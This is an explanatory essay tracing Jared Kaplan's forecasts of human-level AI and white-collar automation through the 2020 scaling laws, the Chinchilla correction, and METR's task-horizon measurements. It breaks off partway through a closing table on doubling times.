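# Jared Kaplan on when AI will match humans and automate white-collar work

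## From physics to scaling laws, 2018 to 2023: a trend without a date

Jared Kaplan is a theoretical physicist and a co-founder and chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In December 2025 he said that AI would be able to do most white-collar work within two to three years. White-collar work here means paid work that mainly involves information, usually done at a computer. The forecast draws attention because Kaplan led the 2020 research that made progress in language models look predictable, and because he helps run a company with early access to new results and a financial stake in them.

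Kaplan began his career in physics and was skeptical of AI at first. He took his doctorate at Harvard in 2009, joined the physics faculty at Johns Hopkins University in 2012, and worked on quantum gravity and particle physics. In *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, a talk at a school for start-up founders, Kaplan (2025) described getting "a little bit frustrated, a little bit bored" with the pace of physics. Friends told him that AI was becoming a very big deal, but he did not believe them because people had been working on it for 50 years. In *Human Level AI by 2030?*, the slides for a 2024 talk, he put his start in the field at about 2018 and wrote that his perspective "slowly shifted". He joined OpenAI as a researcher in 2019, kept his post at Johns Hopkins, and founded Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues from OpenAI.

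Kaplan's forecasts concern human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work. He uses the phrase loosely, often interchangeably with artificial general intelligence (AGI). He has language models in mind. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing (newer models also learn from images and other data). Kaplan gave the example of a sentence about a speaker at a journal club, where "elephant" is a very unlikely next word. In the second phase, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for doing tasks well.

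Pre-training has a natural score, the loss. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability of one in two, the score for that token is 0.7 (the natural logarithm of 2), and if it gave one in ten, the score is 2.3. The loss is the average of these scores over a large body of text the model wasn't trained on, and lower is better. Researchers often convert the loss to perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.7 is a perplexity of about 5.5, roughly the uncertainty of picking among five or six equally likely tokens.

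### The power laws of 2020

In the 2010s people often said that big data was important. Kaplan recalls asking "the dumbest possible question": how big, and how much does it help? He asked the same about larger models. When AI researchers told him that learning converged exponentially, he wanted to know if they were sure it was not a power law.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) set out to measure it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, on 20.3 million web pages (about 23 billion tokens) that Reddit users had linked to and given at least three points of approval. They varied the model's size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion (not counting those that only encode vocabulary and word position) and the amount of text from 22 million tokens to all 23 billion. They also varied the network's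 depth and width, the length of passage it could see, and the amount of text it processed at each step. Training took about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so these choices also determined compute, the total number of operations.

The shape of the network hardly mattered. One with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Size, data and compute mattered a great deal, and the loss followed a power law in each of them: multiply the input by a fixed factor and the loss always shrinks by another fixed factor. A measured formula of this kind is a scaling law. For parameters it reads

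L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, and Nc a constant of about 88 trillion that depends on how the researchers cut text into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The laws for data and compute have the same form with different constants.

| What grows tenfold | Exponent | Change in loss | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% lower | ample data, and training until the loss settles |
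| Data | 0.095 | 20% lower | a large model, with a stop before it overfits |
| Compute | 0.050 | 11% lower | the best model size for the budget, and ample data |

To check the top row: ten times the parameters multiplies the loss by 10^-0.076, which is about 0.84, so the loss falls by 16%. In absolute terms the formula puts a model of 100 million parameters at 2.83, one of a billion at 2.38, and one of ten billion, larger than any the team trained, at 1.99. Each step takes ten times as many parameters as the one before and buys a smaller drop, 0.45 and then 0.38. Compute is a harsher currency. With an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes about a million times as much of it. (The raw data gave 0.057. The team adjusted for inefficient batch sizes and recommended the lower figure for predictions.)

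The returns diminish at a predictable rate, and that regularity impressed Kaplan. The trends ran straight over more than six orders of magnitude, with no sign of bending at the top. Kaplan later called them "as precise as anything that you see in physics or astronomy" and argued that a pattern that has held over many orders of magnitude will probably keep holding for a long time. In 2020, he and his colleagues had been more guarded, writing that they had no solid theory of why the laws held and that without one it was difficult to know when to trust them.

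Kaplan and his colleagues also calculated where their own laws had to fail. They had found that the efficient way to spend extra compute was to make the model much larger while adding text slowly. Eventually, the compute law would predict a lower loss than their data law allowed for so little text. The two laws start to conflict at about a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 9 × 10^23 operations, give or take a factor of ten. The team thought this point was still many orders of magnitude away, but Gopher, a model from the AI company DeepMind, was within that range in 2021, at 5.8 × 10^23 operations. By 2024 Kaplan put the largest training runs at about 10^25.

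### The Chinchilla correction

The models kept improving past that point, partly because the advice on text was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, to find the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and the amount of text. Under Kaplan's rule, a compute budget ten times larger should go to a model 5.5 times the size, trained on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team, at DeepMind, found that the two should grow equally, or about 3.2 times each.

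They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text instead of 300 billion. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, it averaged 67.5%, beating Gopher by more than 7%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that Kaplan helped create, was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

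Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the error in the earlier analysis mainly to the learning rate, which sets how large an adjustment the model makes at each step and which developers lower gradually over a run. Kaplan's team used one schedule for every run. Loss measured partway through a run, before the learning rate had dropped, was therefore higher than it would have been in a run planned for that amount of text. This made training on less text look less effective than it was, which contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. Many of Kaplan's models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann's team saw a slight curve in the trend that only larger models reveal. It is less certain whether the schedule explains most of the gap between the two results.

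What survived was the thing Kaplan cared about. Hoffmann's team fitted the loss with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where D is the number of tokens and E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would suffer, because human text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as power laws in size and data. More compute still buys a lower loss at a rate one can work out in advance. For a forecaster the correction was, if anything, good news, since developers had been getting less out of their compute than they could have. It also nearly dissolves the collision of 2020: if text grows with the square root of compute, Kaplan's data exponent of 0.095 turns into about 0.048 per unit of compute, almost the same as his 0.050. The cost is a much larger appetite for text, and the supply of text is a more awkward thing to extrapolate than the supply of chips.

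### From loss to years, and from loss to work

The horizontal axis of a scaling law is parameters, tokens or operations, never time. Using one to predict the year of human-level AI also requires a forecast of how fast the inputs will grow and a level of loss, or of some other measure, at which a model would match people at most cognitive work. The 2020 paper contains neither. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, was already looking for such a threshold, and in January 2020 it consulted Kaplan for a study of how much compute would match human performance. But the conversation, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Professor Jared Kaplan, Professor of Physics, Johns Hopkins University* (2020), centred on how Landauer's principle, a physical lower limit on the energy it takes to erase a bit of information, applies to the brain.

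The loss would have been a poor basis for predicting a date in any case. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined losses that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models, all measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Anyone who had extrapolated from the first three years to predict when the loss would cross some threshold would have named a date that was much too late.

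The link between loss and skill is even looser, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged. They left for future work whether a lower loss improves performance on relevant language tasks, and warned that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements". They compared this to economic growth, which looks smooth in total but doesn't show which technologies lie behind it. Striking new abilities may therefore appear while the loss curve continues as before, and forecasters can't tell from the curve which ones will appear or when.

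Researchers have since closed some of this gap. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a simple power law links the training budget to the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks, provided the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. Many in the field had thought such predictions unreliable. But benchmarks are sets of test questions, so accuracy on them doesn't directly measure how well a model would do most jobs.

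Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between pre-training loss and capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) accepts this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but notes that it does not depend on the later phase, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, puts more weight on loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he regards the pace of improvement in prediction as key to understanding the course of AI. Neither Kaplan nor Pachocki offers a way to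 infer from loss which occupations AI could automate.

Such a conversion would have to account for capability (what AI can do) and, separately, displacement (people losing work because of it). Displacement depends not only on models but also on prices, laws, habits and employers, which the 2020 formulas don't cover.

### How Kaplan talked about it at the time

In his public talks in these years, Kaplan mostly explained scaling laws, then a new finding, to other physicists. In the abstract for *Machine Learning and How Physicists Can Think About It* (2020), a June colloquium, he offered "some comparisons and projections to see where it could be headed", and said he would cover his own scaling laws if time permitted. By the autumn his titles mentioned the laws: *GPT-3, the most powerful language model, and neural scaling laws* (2020) in September and *Neural Scaling Laws and GPT-3* (2020) in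 October. For *Scaling Laws in Machine Learning and GPT-3*, at Rutgers University in January 2021, he promised to show that the laws were "both precise and very universal" and to explain what they suggested for the future. His later slides give the title of the talk in about 2021 as "Scaling Laws, GPT-3, and Self-Supervision". Self-supervision means that a model learns from raw text without human labels.

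Kaplan's fullest statement of his outlook from before 2024 is a radio-style interview, Nature and Science Podcast's *Looking Back at AI Scaling with Anthropic Co-Founder Jared Kaplan* (2023). Its date is uncertain. The host calls it a 2023 conversation but also says Kaplan was just starting at Anthropic, and Kaplan talks about GPT-3 as the most recent model, which would fit 2021 better. He said that GPT-3 did better than the average American high-school student on some SAT questions, including word analogies, and that models with less data or smaller networks did steadily worse. He concluded from trends like these that "even more intelligent systems" were coming "in the relatively near future". He saw no reason why an AI system could not become much more intelligent than people.

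Kaplan was confident that AI would improve but vague about when. "More intelligent" than GPT-3 was a low bar, and when the host asked whether AI could take on the deep questions of physics, he thought it possible but did not expect it "very soon". He thought his new colleagues were so cautious because AI researchers of the 1960s and 1970s had a reputation for promising machines smarter than people within a year or so, and their successors feared being accused of crying wolf. He said that, as a physicist, he had none of that "collective trauma".

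Even so, Kaplan gave no year for human-level AI in the 2020 paper, the abstracts of these talks or the interview, though he may well have given one aloud in a lecture or to a reporter. A year first appeared in this line of talks in 2024, when he put 2030 in the title with a question mark after it.

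## Human-level AI by 2030: the argument of 2024

On 5 June 2024 Kaplan gave a half-hour online talk to Strings 2024, a conference of string theorists at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In the abstract, he called it "plausible" that AI would outdo people at research in theoretical physics by about 2030. In an earlier seminar for physicists, *Notes on Rapid AI Progress*, he had predicted "enormous impacts on pretty much everything" without giving a date. He joked that next year's title would be "Buy canned goods and tin foil hats", after showing how his titles had changed over the years.

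"Plausible" is a weak word, and Kaplan attached no probability to it. He also spent little time on physics. The mathematician and blogger Peter Woit, a long-standing critic of string theory, read the slides and complained that they had many generalities about AI and little about AI doing theoretical physics (Woit (2024), in *Strings 2024*). Kaplan's argument was about human-level AI in general, and the ability to do physics would follow from it.

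### Four steps

On his slides, Kaplan set out the argument roughly like this:

1. AI progress is easy. It comes mostly from spending more resources, and scaling up has replaced complicated algorithms.
2. Progress is predictable, because scaling laws tie it to data, parameters and compute.
3. The largest systems are approaching human level.
4. Challenges remain, for example in automating science, but there are "no compelling blockers at all" in his opinion.

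Kaplan had decent evidence that the resources could keep growing. The most expensive training runs with published costs were still around $100 million, and he thought spending could grow a hundredfold even by the standards of pure science projects. At constant chip prices, that would pay for a model only ten times larger, because efficient training needs text in proportion to model size, so the cost rises with the square of the size.

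The compute needed to run a model, however, rises only in proportion to its size. Kaplan concluded from this that whoever can train one powerful AI can run millions of copies of it, and his own figures roughly support him. Hardware that processes 10^13 words of training text in four months is handling about a million words a second. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per word as running does, so the same hardware could in principle write three million words a second, enough for a million copies working at the pace of human speech.

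The third step is much weaker. Scaling laws predict loss, and he had no comparable formula for the distance to human level. His slide on the subject was titled "A Cartoon of AI Capabilities". Near the end, while explaining why all this frightened him, he described AI as a ten-year-old field with almost no quantitative predictions. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that progress is predictable, unless the claim covers only the loss. The 2030 date was his judgment of how long the remaining problems would take, and he never derived it from anything on the slides.

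### Training runs and brains

Kaplan came closest to offering a yardstick when he made a comparison with the brain, which he called "ultra naive". He assumed that the brain has 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and that each fires about once a second. That gives 3 × 10^24 operations over three billion seconds, or about 95 years. The largest training runs already used about 10^25 operations, roughly three times as many.

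If human-level AI needed only as much computation as this estimate gives for a brain over a long lifetime, it would already have arrived by 2024. Models in 2024 had used more than that, but they could not do most cognitive work. Predicting a future date therefore requires a guess about how much less efficient training is than a brain, and the date depends almost entirely on that guess. Kaplan noted that AI systems learn perhaps a thousand times less efficiently than people, or worse. If that factor applies to compute, human-level AI would need 3 × 10^27 operations, which developers would reach in 2028 if the largest training runs grow fourfold a year. If the factor is a million, they would get there in 2033.

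The comparison has other problems. It isn't clear that one synapse firing is equivalent to one multiplication, and a newborn's brain already has wiring shaped by a very long period of evolution. Kaplan said he had no idea how the brain works and did not suggest that AI works the same way. The comparison is useful for little more than countering the view that computers are still far too small.

### The remaining gaps

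The argument therefore depends mostly on its fourth step, the absence of blockers. Kaplan named four technical gaps and expected none of them to delay progress for long.

Kaplan was most confident about multimodality, the handling of images, video and audio as well as text. He called it easy and cheap, and pointed to Flamingo, a DeepMind model that combined images and text. A year later he joked that models still lacked a sense of smell. But he listed robotics among the things left to do.

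AI's ability to reason had once been one of Kaplan's biggest doubts. By 2024 he thought simple methods could address it, such as letting a model work through a problem on a "scratch pad" before answering. Many in the field he was addressing would have disagreed. In the comments under Woit's post, the physicist Douglas Natelson said he had asked chatbots whether a pound of feathers or two pounds of hammers weighs more. Every one he had tried answered that they weigh the same, though he soon added that Gemini and Perplexity now got it right.

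Kaplan's answer has held up well. Developers used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length, and according to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, by early 2025 systems that won coding competitions had replaced ones that could hardly multiply two numbers. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 AI-written papers in mathematics and computer science, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist, describes mathematicians who wonder how they personally will cope in *An AI Apocalypse, but Just for You*, a post on his blog 4gravitons.

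The way the gap closed gives less support to his second step. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. In June 2024 Kaplan still presented reinforcement learning as a finishing step that makes people like a model's answers more. He was right that models would get better at reasoning, but a straight line through the earlier capability scores would have underestimated how fast they improved.

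Kaplan called long-term planning "scary" and knew that others had big doubts about it. He expected models to learn it by imitating people, and thought the only real difficulty would be recognizing and fixing mistakes. By 2026 models could carry out long technical projects. In August of that year von Hippel challenged AI companies to compute a nine-loop scattering amplitude, a very precise calculation of how particles interact in a simplified theory. He chose it because physicists knew the method but the computation seemed out of reach. About a month later, von Hippel (2026) reported in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, a guest post for Anthropic, that Claude had done it. On his own blog, 4gravitons, he put the cost at around $1,000 and disclosed that Anthropic had paid him for his time. He also noted that another group got most of the result at about the same time with much less help from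 AI.

Imitation was probably not the main route, however. In June 2025 Kaplan described a path in which developers keep building longer and more complex tasks and train models on them with reinforcement learning. He called this the worst case for AI progress because it takes so much work, but he expected companies to do it if they had to.

The last gap was efficient, human-like learning. Kaplan thought progress in games suggested the problem might be solvable, but argued that AI could transform the world without such learning. He seems to have been right about mathematics and code, but I'm less sure about ordinary jobs, partly because a version of the problem reappeared in his own list of June 2025. He said then that models still needed the knowledge of an organization that someone gains by working there for years, and a memory of their progress on long tasks. A new employee picks up both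 from a modest amount of experience.

### The objections he raised against himself

Kaplan was concerned about a shortage of data. Language models were already training on as much text as all the books in the world. He didn't expect this to stop progress, since video holds far more data and the internet far more text. He estimated that the internet holds about 10^15 words, against the 10^13 in a large training set. If text has to grow with the square root of compute, as the Chinchilla results imply, a hundred times the text would support ten thousand times the compute. But much of the internet is junk or duplicates. If a tenth of it is usable, it would support only a hundred times the compute, and if only a hundredth is usable, developers had already run out. Developers have since eased the problem by turning to reinforcement learning, which uses tasks as well as text. In 2025 Kaplan said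 Anthropic was making those tasks with a mixture of AI and human work.

Kaplan also asked himself whether he was just crazy. He answered "Definitely possible!" and called it a huge source of doubt. No technical argument can answer that doubt. A forecaster can only lower his confidence, and because Kaplan had never given a number, nobody can tell how far he lowered his. He did tell the physicists that they would be needed even if progress were half as fast as he expected.

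The objection Kaplan found most compelling was that if AI will be able to automate knowledge work in about five years, its share of the economy should already be much larger. The reasoning is that AI's abilities improve gradually, so a system five years short of doing most office work should already be able to do a fair amount of it, and companies should be paying for that. If they aren't, the systems may be less capable than their test scores suggest.

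He left the question open on the slide. Part of an answer is that a small share can grow quickly. A share of 0.1% that triples every year becomes 24% in five years. The growth rate is therefore more informative than the level, but the forecast requires the share to triple several years in a row.

### Electricity and the factory

In June 2025 Kaplan offered an explanation, arguing that one of the main bottlenecks was that AI was developing too quickly for people to build it into products, companies and science. He compared this to the adoption of electricity. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, but the larger gains came when they changed how the factory worked. A steam engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. With a small motor on each machine, owners could arrange the floor around the work.

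If adoption is slow, AI's small share of the economy in 2024 is weak evidence against the forecast that models will reach human-level capability by 2030. But slow adoption is not evidence for that date either, since it would keep the share small whether human-level AI was five years away or twenty.

The comparison with electricity weakens a forecast that AI will actually take over the work. American factories needed about four decades, from the 1880s to the 1920s, to reorganize around electricity, although the motors worked long before the reorganization was complete. Kaplan proposed using AI to integrate AI, since a capable enough AI, unlike a motor, might redesign the workplace around itself. But this requires knowledge of how the particular organization works, which he had listed in the same talk as something models still lacked, so AI would have to improve further before it could speed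 up its own adoption in this way.

Some of the delay comes from limits on capability rather than integration. Kaplan pointed out that some tasks need a model to be right only 70% of the time, while others need 99.9%. If a company holds back because a model fails one time in ten, better integration only partly helps. In mathematics, by contrast, models have shown capability that has little immediate economic use. Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of any of OpenAI's October results, though he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas.

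### What AI would automate first

Kaplan expected low-stakes, data-rich work, such as art and programming, to be the easiest to automate, and thought nursing might come last. He avoided claiming that robotics or self-driving cars were easy, so his order already separated work at a screen from physical work with people and machinery.

Programming did come early. By June 2025 Kaplan saw an "explosion" of AI use in coding, and he suggested finance, other spreadsheet work and law as areas still open to AI, though regulation might slow its use in law. He had also told the string theorists that AI was best at art and style and worst at reasoning and math, but that order has since shifted. The likely reason, which he gave in his 2025 talk, is that reinforcement learning works most easily where a computer can check the answer, as with code that must pass tests or a math problem with a known solution.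 Good jokes, poems and research taste are harder to reward. How easily the work can be checked turned out to matter at least as much as the stakes or the supply of data.

Theoretical physics falls on both sides of that line. Much of it is calculation and proof, and Kaplan observed that physicists can make progress just by thinking, without waiting for an experiment. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) described how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had found a simple formula for certain interactions of gluons, the particles that bind quarks together. Human physicists had chosen the problem, set up the framework and verified the result. That autumn OpenAI produced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, the type of theory behind the Standard Model of particle physics, exists as well-defined mathematics. A committee of physicists found that OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish this.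 Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

By January 2026 Kaplan had made his forecast more specific. He told the journalist Natalie Wolchover there was "like a 50% chance" that in two or three years AI would mostly replace theoretical physicists, writing papers as good as those of the eminent physicist Edward Witten "pretty autonomously". Wolchover (2026) also quoted Cari Cesarotti, a postdoctoral researcher at CERN, in *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?* Cesarotti doubted the forecast and thought AI was making people worse at physics.

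Von Hippel granted the capability for the sake of argument but still rejected the conclusion. *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (4gravitons, 2026) points out that universities hire people who can win grants, and an AI can't apply for one. He expected physicists to adopt the technology unevenly, one subfield at a time, with some banning it. The open question about the capability itself is whether AI can decide what is worth working on. At a debate covered by Physics World in March 2026, four experts largely agreed that this kind of taste was the human contribution, but two of them predicted that AI may learn to ask good questions within a decade.

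## Task horizons and a shorter estimate, 2025

Kaplan seems to have shortened his estimate in the spring of 2025. On 1 April the technology writer Azeem Azhar released an interview with him, Exponential View's *Are we ready for human-level AI by 2030?* (2025). According to the episode notes, Kaplan now thought human-level AI likely "in 2-3 years instead of by 2030", which means spring 2027 to spring 2028. The producers wrote that summary, and it may leave out a probability or a condition that Kaplan gave during the almost seven minutes he spent on his updated prediction.

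A week later Kaplan gave a talk titled "Human Level AI by 2030" at the Perimeter Institute, a physics research center in Canada. The title still gave 2030, as in 2024, but no longer had a question mark. The title is consistent with his estimate from the week before, since AI that arrives in 2027 has arrived by 2030, and he may have chosen it months ahead, as speakers often do. Neither the title nor the notes give a probability, so it is hard to tell how far his view had shifted.

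### How METR measures a task horizon

Two weeks before the interview came out, METR published a chart with a time axis, which the scaling laws lacked. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured models by the length of the tasks they could finish, based on how long those tasks take a skilled person.

They assembled 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 were mostly software problems of between a minute and 30 hours, and seven were machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. Professionals with about five years' experience made over 800 timed attempts, and the team took the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. For 21 tasks it had to estimate. The team then ran each model about eight times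 per task and fitted a curve:

P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the model's 50% task horizon. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Across the leading models, it doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

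A model with a two-hour horizon has even odds on two-hour tasks on average, but not on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. The model always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Models usually finish tasks faster than people do, so the horizon also doesn't measure how long a model can work alone.

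### What Kaplan took from it

In his talk to start-up founders on 16 June 2025, Kaplan called METR's result "yet another scaling trend". Unlike the scaling laws of 2020, it tracks progress by release date instead of compute. The trend therefore combines the effects of increased spending, better algorithms and new training methods, and nobody can say how much each contributes. Kwa and colleagues thought slower growth in compute could flatten the trend, while training models as agents or automating AI research could steepen it.

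Kaplan attributed the trend to scaling in both phases of training. For reinforcement learning, he cited the researcher Andy Jones, who had worked alone about four years earlier with perhaps a single graphics processor. Jones couldn't afford to study Go, so he trained models on Hex, a simpler board game, and found that playing strength rose in straight lines as he scaled up. Kaplan thought the field had been slow to notice this.

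He extrapolated from this trend that, over the next few years, models might handle tasks that take people days, weeks, months or even years. Eventually, millions of models working together might do the work of whole organizations, and in theoretical physics they might make fifty years of progress in days or weeks. He gave no year for human-level AI in this talk.

The last part of that picture goes beyond what METR measured, because its chart doesn't measure how well many AI systems would divide up and coordinate an organization's work. METR counts only work that people can't easily split up, so it treats a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

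### Why fixing a few more mistakes could double the horizon

A listener asked why task horizons should grow exponentially when, in the scaling laws, exponential growth in compute improves the loss only slowly. Kaplan said "I don't know," then guessed that long tasks depend on noticing when a plan has gone wrong and fixing it. A model may need only a modest gain in intelligence to notice one or two more mistakes, but it then gets twice as far before getting stuck.

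A simple calculation, which is not Kaplan's, illustrates how correcting errors could lengthen a model's task horizon. Suppose a model has a 1% chance in each minute of a task of making an error it never recovers from. Its chance of finishing a task of t minutes is 0.99^t, which falls to one half at about 69 minutes. If the model learns to correct half of those errors, the rate falls to 0.5% a minute and the horizon rises to about 138 minutes.

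If the error rate fell only in proportion to the loss, halving it would take about a million times the compute, based on the 2020 exponent. Kaplan's guess therefore holds only if self-correction improves much faster than prediction. METR's records of failed attempts give it some support. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, but 2 of 32 by o1, a later OpenAI reasoning model. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4, and the tasks it failed were harder. The guess also doesn't explain why developers would halve the error rate at regular intervals. Kaplan himself said of his explanation, "those are just words", and called the empirical trend more interesting.

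In the same model, the horizon is much shorter if the required success rate is higher than 50%. At a 1% error rate, the 80% horizon is only 22 minutes, about a third of the 50% horizon. In METR's data, the 50% horizon is four to six times the 80% horizon, so a constant error rate is too simple. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates that it takes about 14 months, or two doublings, for models to reach 80% success on tasks that earlier models completed 50% of the time. For 99% reliability, the simple model gives a horizon of one minute. Raising that to the current 50% horizon would take six doublings, or three and a half years at seven months each. METR does not report 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks to measure them.

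### The missing ingredients and the "worst case"

Kaplan thought that what remained before human-level AI was "relatively simple". He said AI still needed organizational knowledge, memory, and better oversight, by which he meant the ability to judge hard, fuzzy work finely enough to train on it.

METR's data suggest that the gap in organizational knowledge is large. On a small set of METR's internal software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. If that ratio held for longer tasks, a horizon of one working month (167 hours) would correspond to 9 to 33 hours of work by an insider. Models had progressed further on memory. Kaplan said Claude 4, released that spring, could save notes as files and resume a task after filling its context window, the amount of text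 it can handle at once.

Oversight matters most for the "worst case" route of reinforcement learning on ever longer and harder tasks. A listener asked how this could work in fields other than coding, since coding products already supply a signal of success. Kaplan gave the example of an academic career, where rewarding a model only if it won tenure would mean waiting six or seven years for a single result, which he called "ridiculous". He instead proposed training a second AI to supervise the first and tell it along the way what it was doing well or badly.

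This is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark in the session that people can often judge work they couldn't do themselves, while an AI's judgment is much closer to its ability to produce the work. He concluded that people would be useful as managers who check the output. But if AI judgment is that limited, an AI supervisor has less to teach. Evidence from late 2026 also suggests that AI judgment is limited. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

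### What would count as failure

Kaplan found it hard to tell the interviewer what evidence would convince him that the scaling curve was bending. He mostly used scaling laws to check whether a training run was broken, and if he saw a deviation, he would first suspect that his team had made a mistake, perhaps in the network's design or its numerical precision. It would take a lot to persuade him that scaling itself was failing, because over five years it had repeatedly seemed to fail when "we were doing it wrong".

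This is a sensible rule for someone running experiments. A pattern that has held over many orders of magnitude deserves more trust than recently written code, and the diagnosis can be checked by fixing the suspected fault and seeing whether results return to the trend. The rule is less satisfactory for a forecast, because Kaplan did not say how many failed repairs, or how much time, would lead him to blame the law instead of the engineers. Almost any disappointing result is therefore compatible with the claim that scaling works. He could have said, for instance, that he would change his mind if several well-funded companies all fell below the trend for two years and none found a fault.

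His other claims are easier to test. Researchers can check whether task horizons reach weeks within a few years. His estimate of "two to three years" for human-level AI also has an end date, although people may disagree about what counts as human-level.

### Horizons in 2026

Task horizons have grown faster than the seven-month doubling time Kaplan quoted. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a revised set of 228 tasks. The doubling time measured from 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but it was 131 days when measured from 2023 and only 89 days from 2024. In March, Cotra (2026) estimated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Her January forecasts for the year, which had a median of 24 hours for December, already looked too conservative.

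By then METR's estimates were becoming less reliable. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR had timed people on just 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

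The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10%. But if the human timings were systematically off by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

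A larger doubt is what the time horizon means outside the test. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Its test uses self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate to less messy ones.

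Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between METR's horizons and real work is very wide. He used scores on other benchmarks to estimate a METR-style horizon for the best models on 1 September 2026, and got 26.7 hours at 80% success. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for real work inside the company. When he compared the same models on both measures, the ratio fell to 33. His 26.7-hour figure is a reconstruction rather than a METR measurement, and critics have objected that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Even if those problems account for most of the gap, a week-long horizon on METR's tasks would not mean that a model can do a week of office work.

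### How far the date moves

The table shows how the doubling time affects when a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would reach 167 hours, which takes 7.4 doublings (2^7.4 ≈ 167). It gives the dates at three speeds and assumes that 80% horizons are five times shorter. This too is an illustration, not a calculation Kaplan made.

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50% success | Month-long tasks at 80% success |
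|---|---|---|
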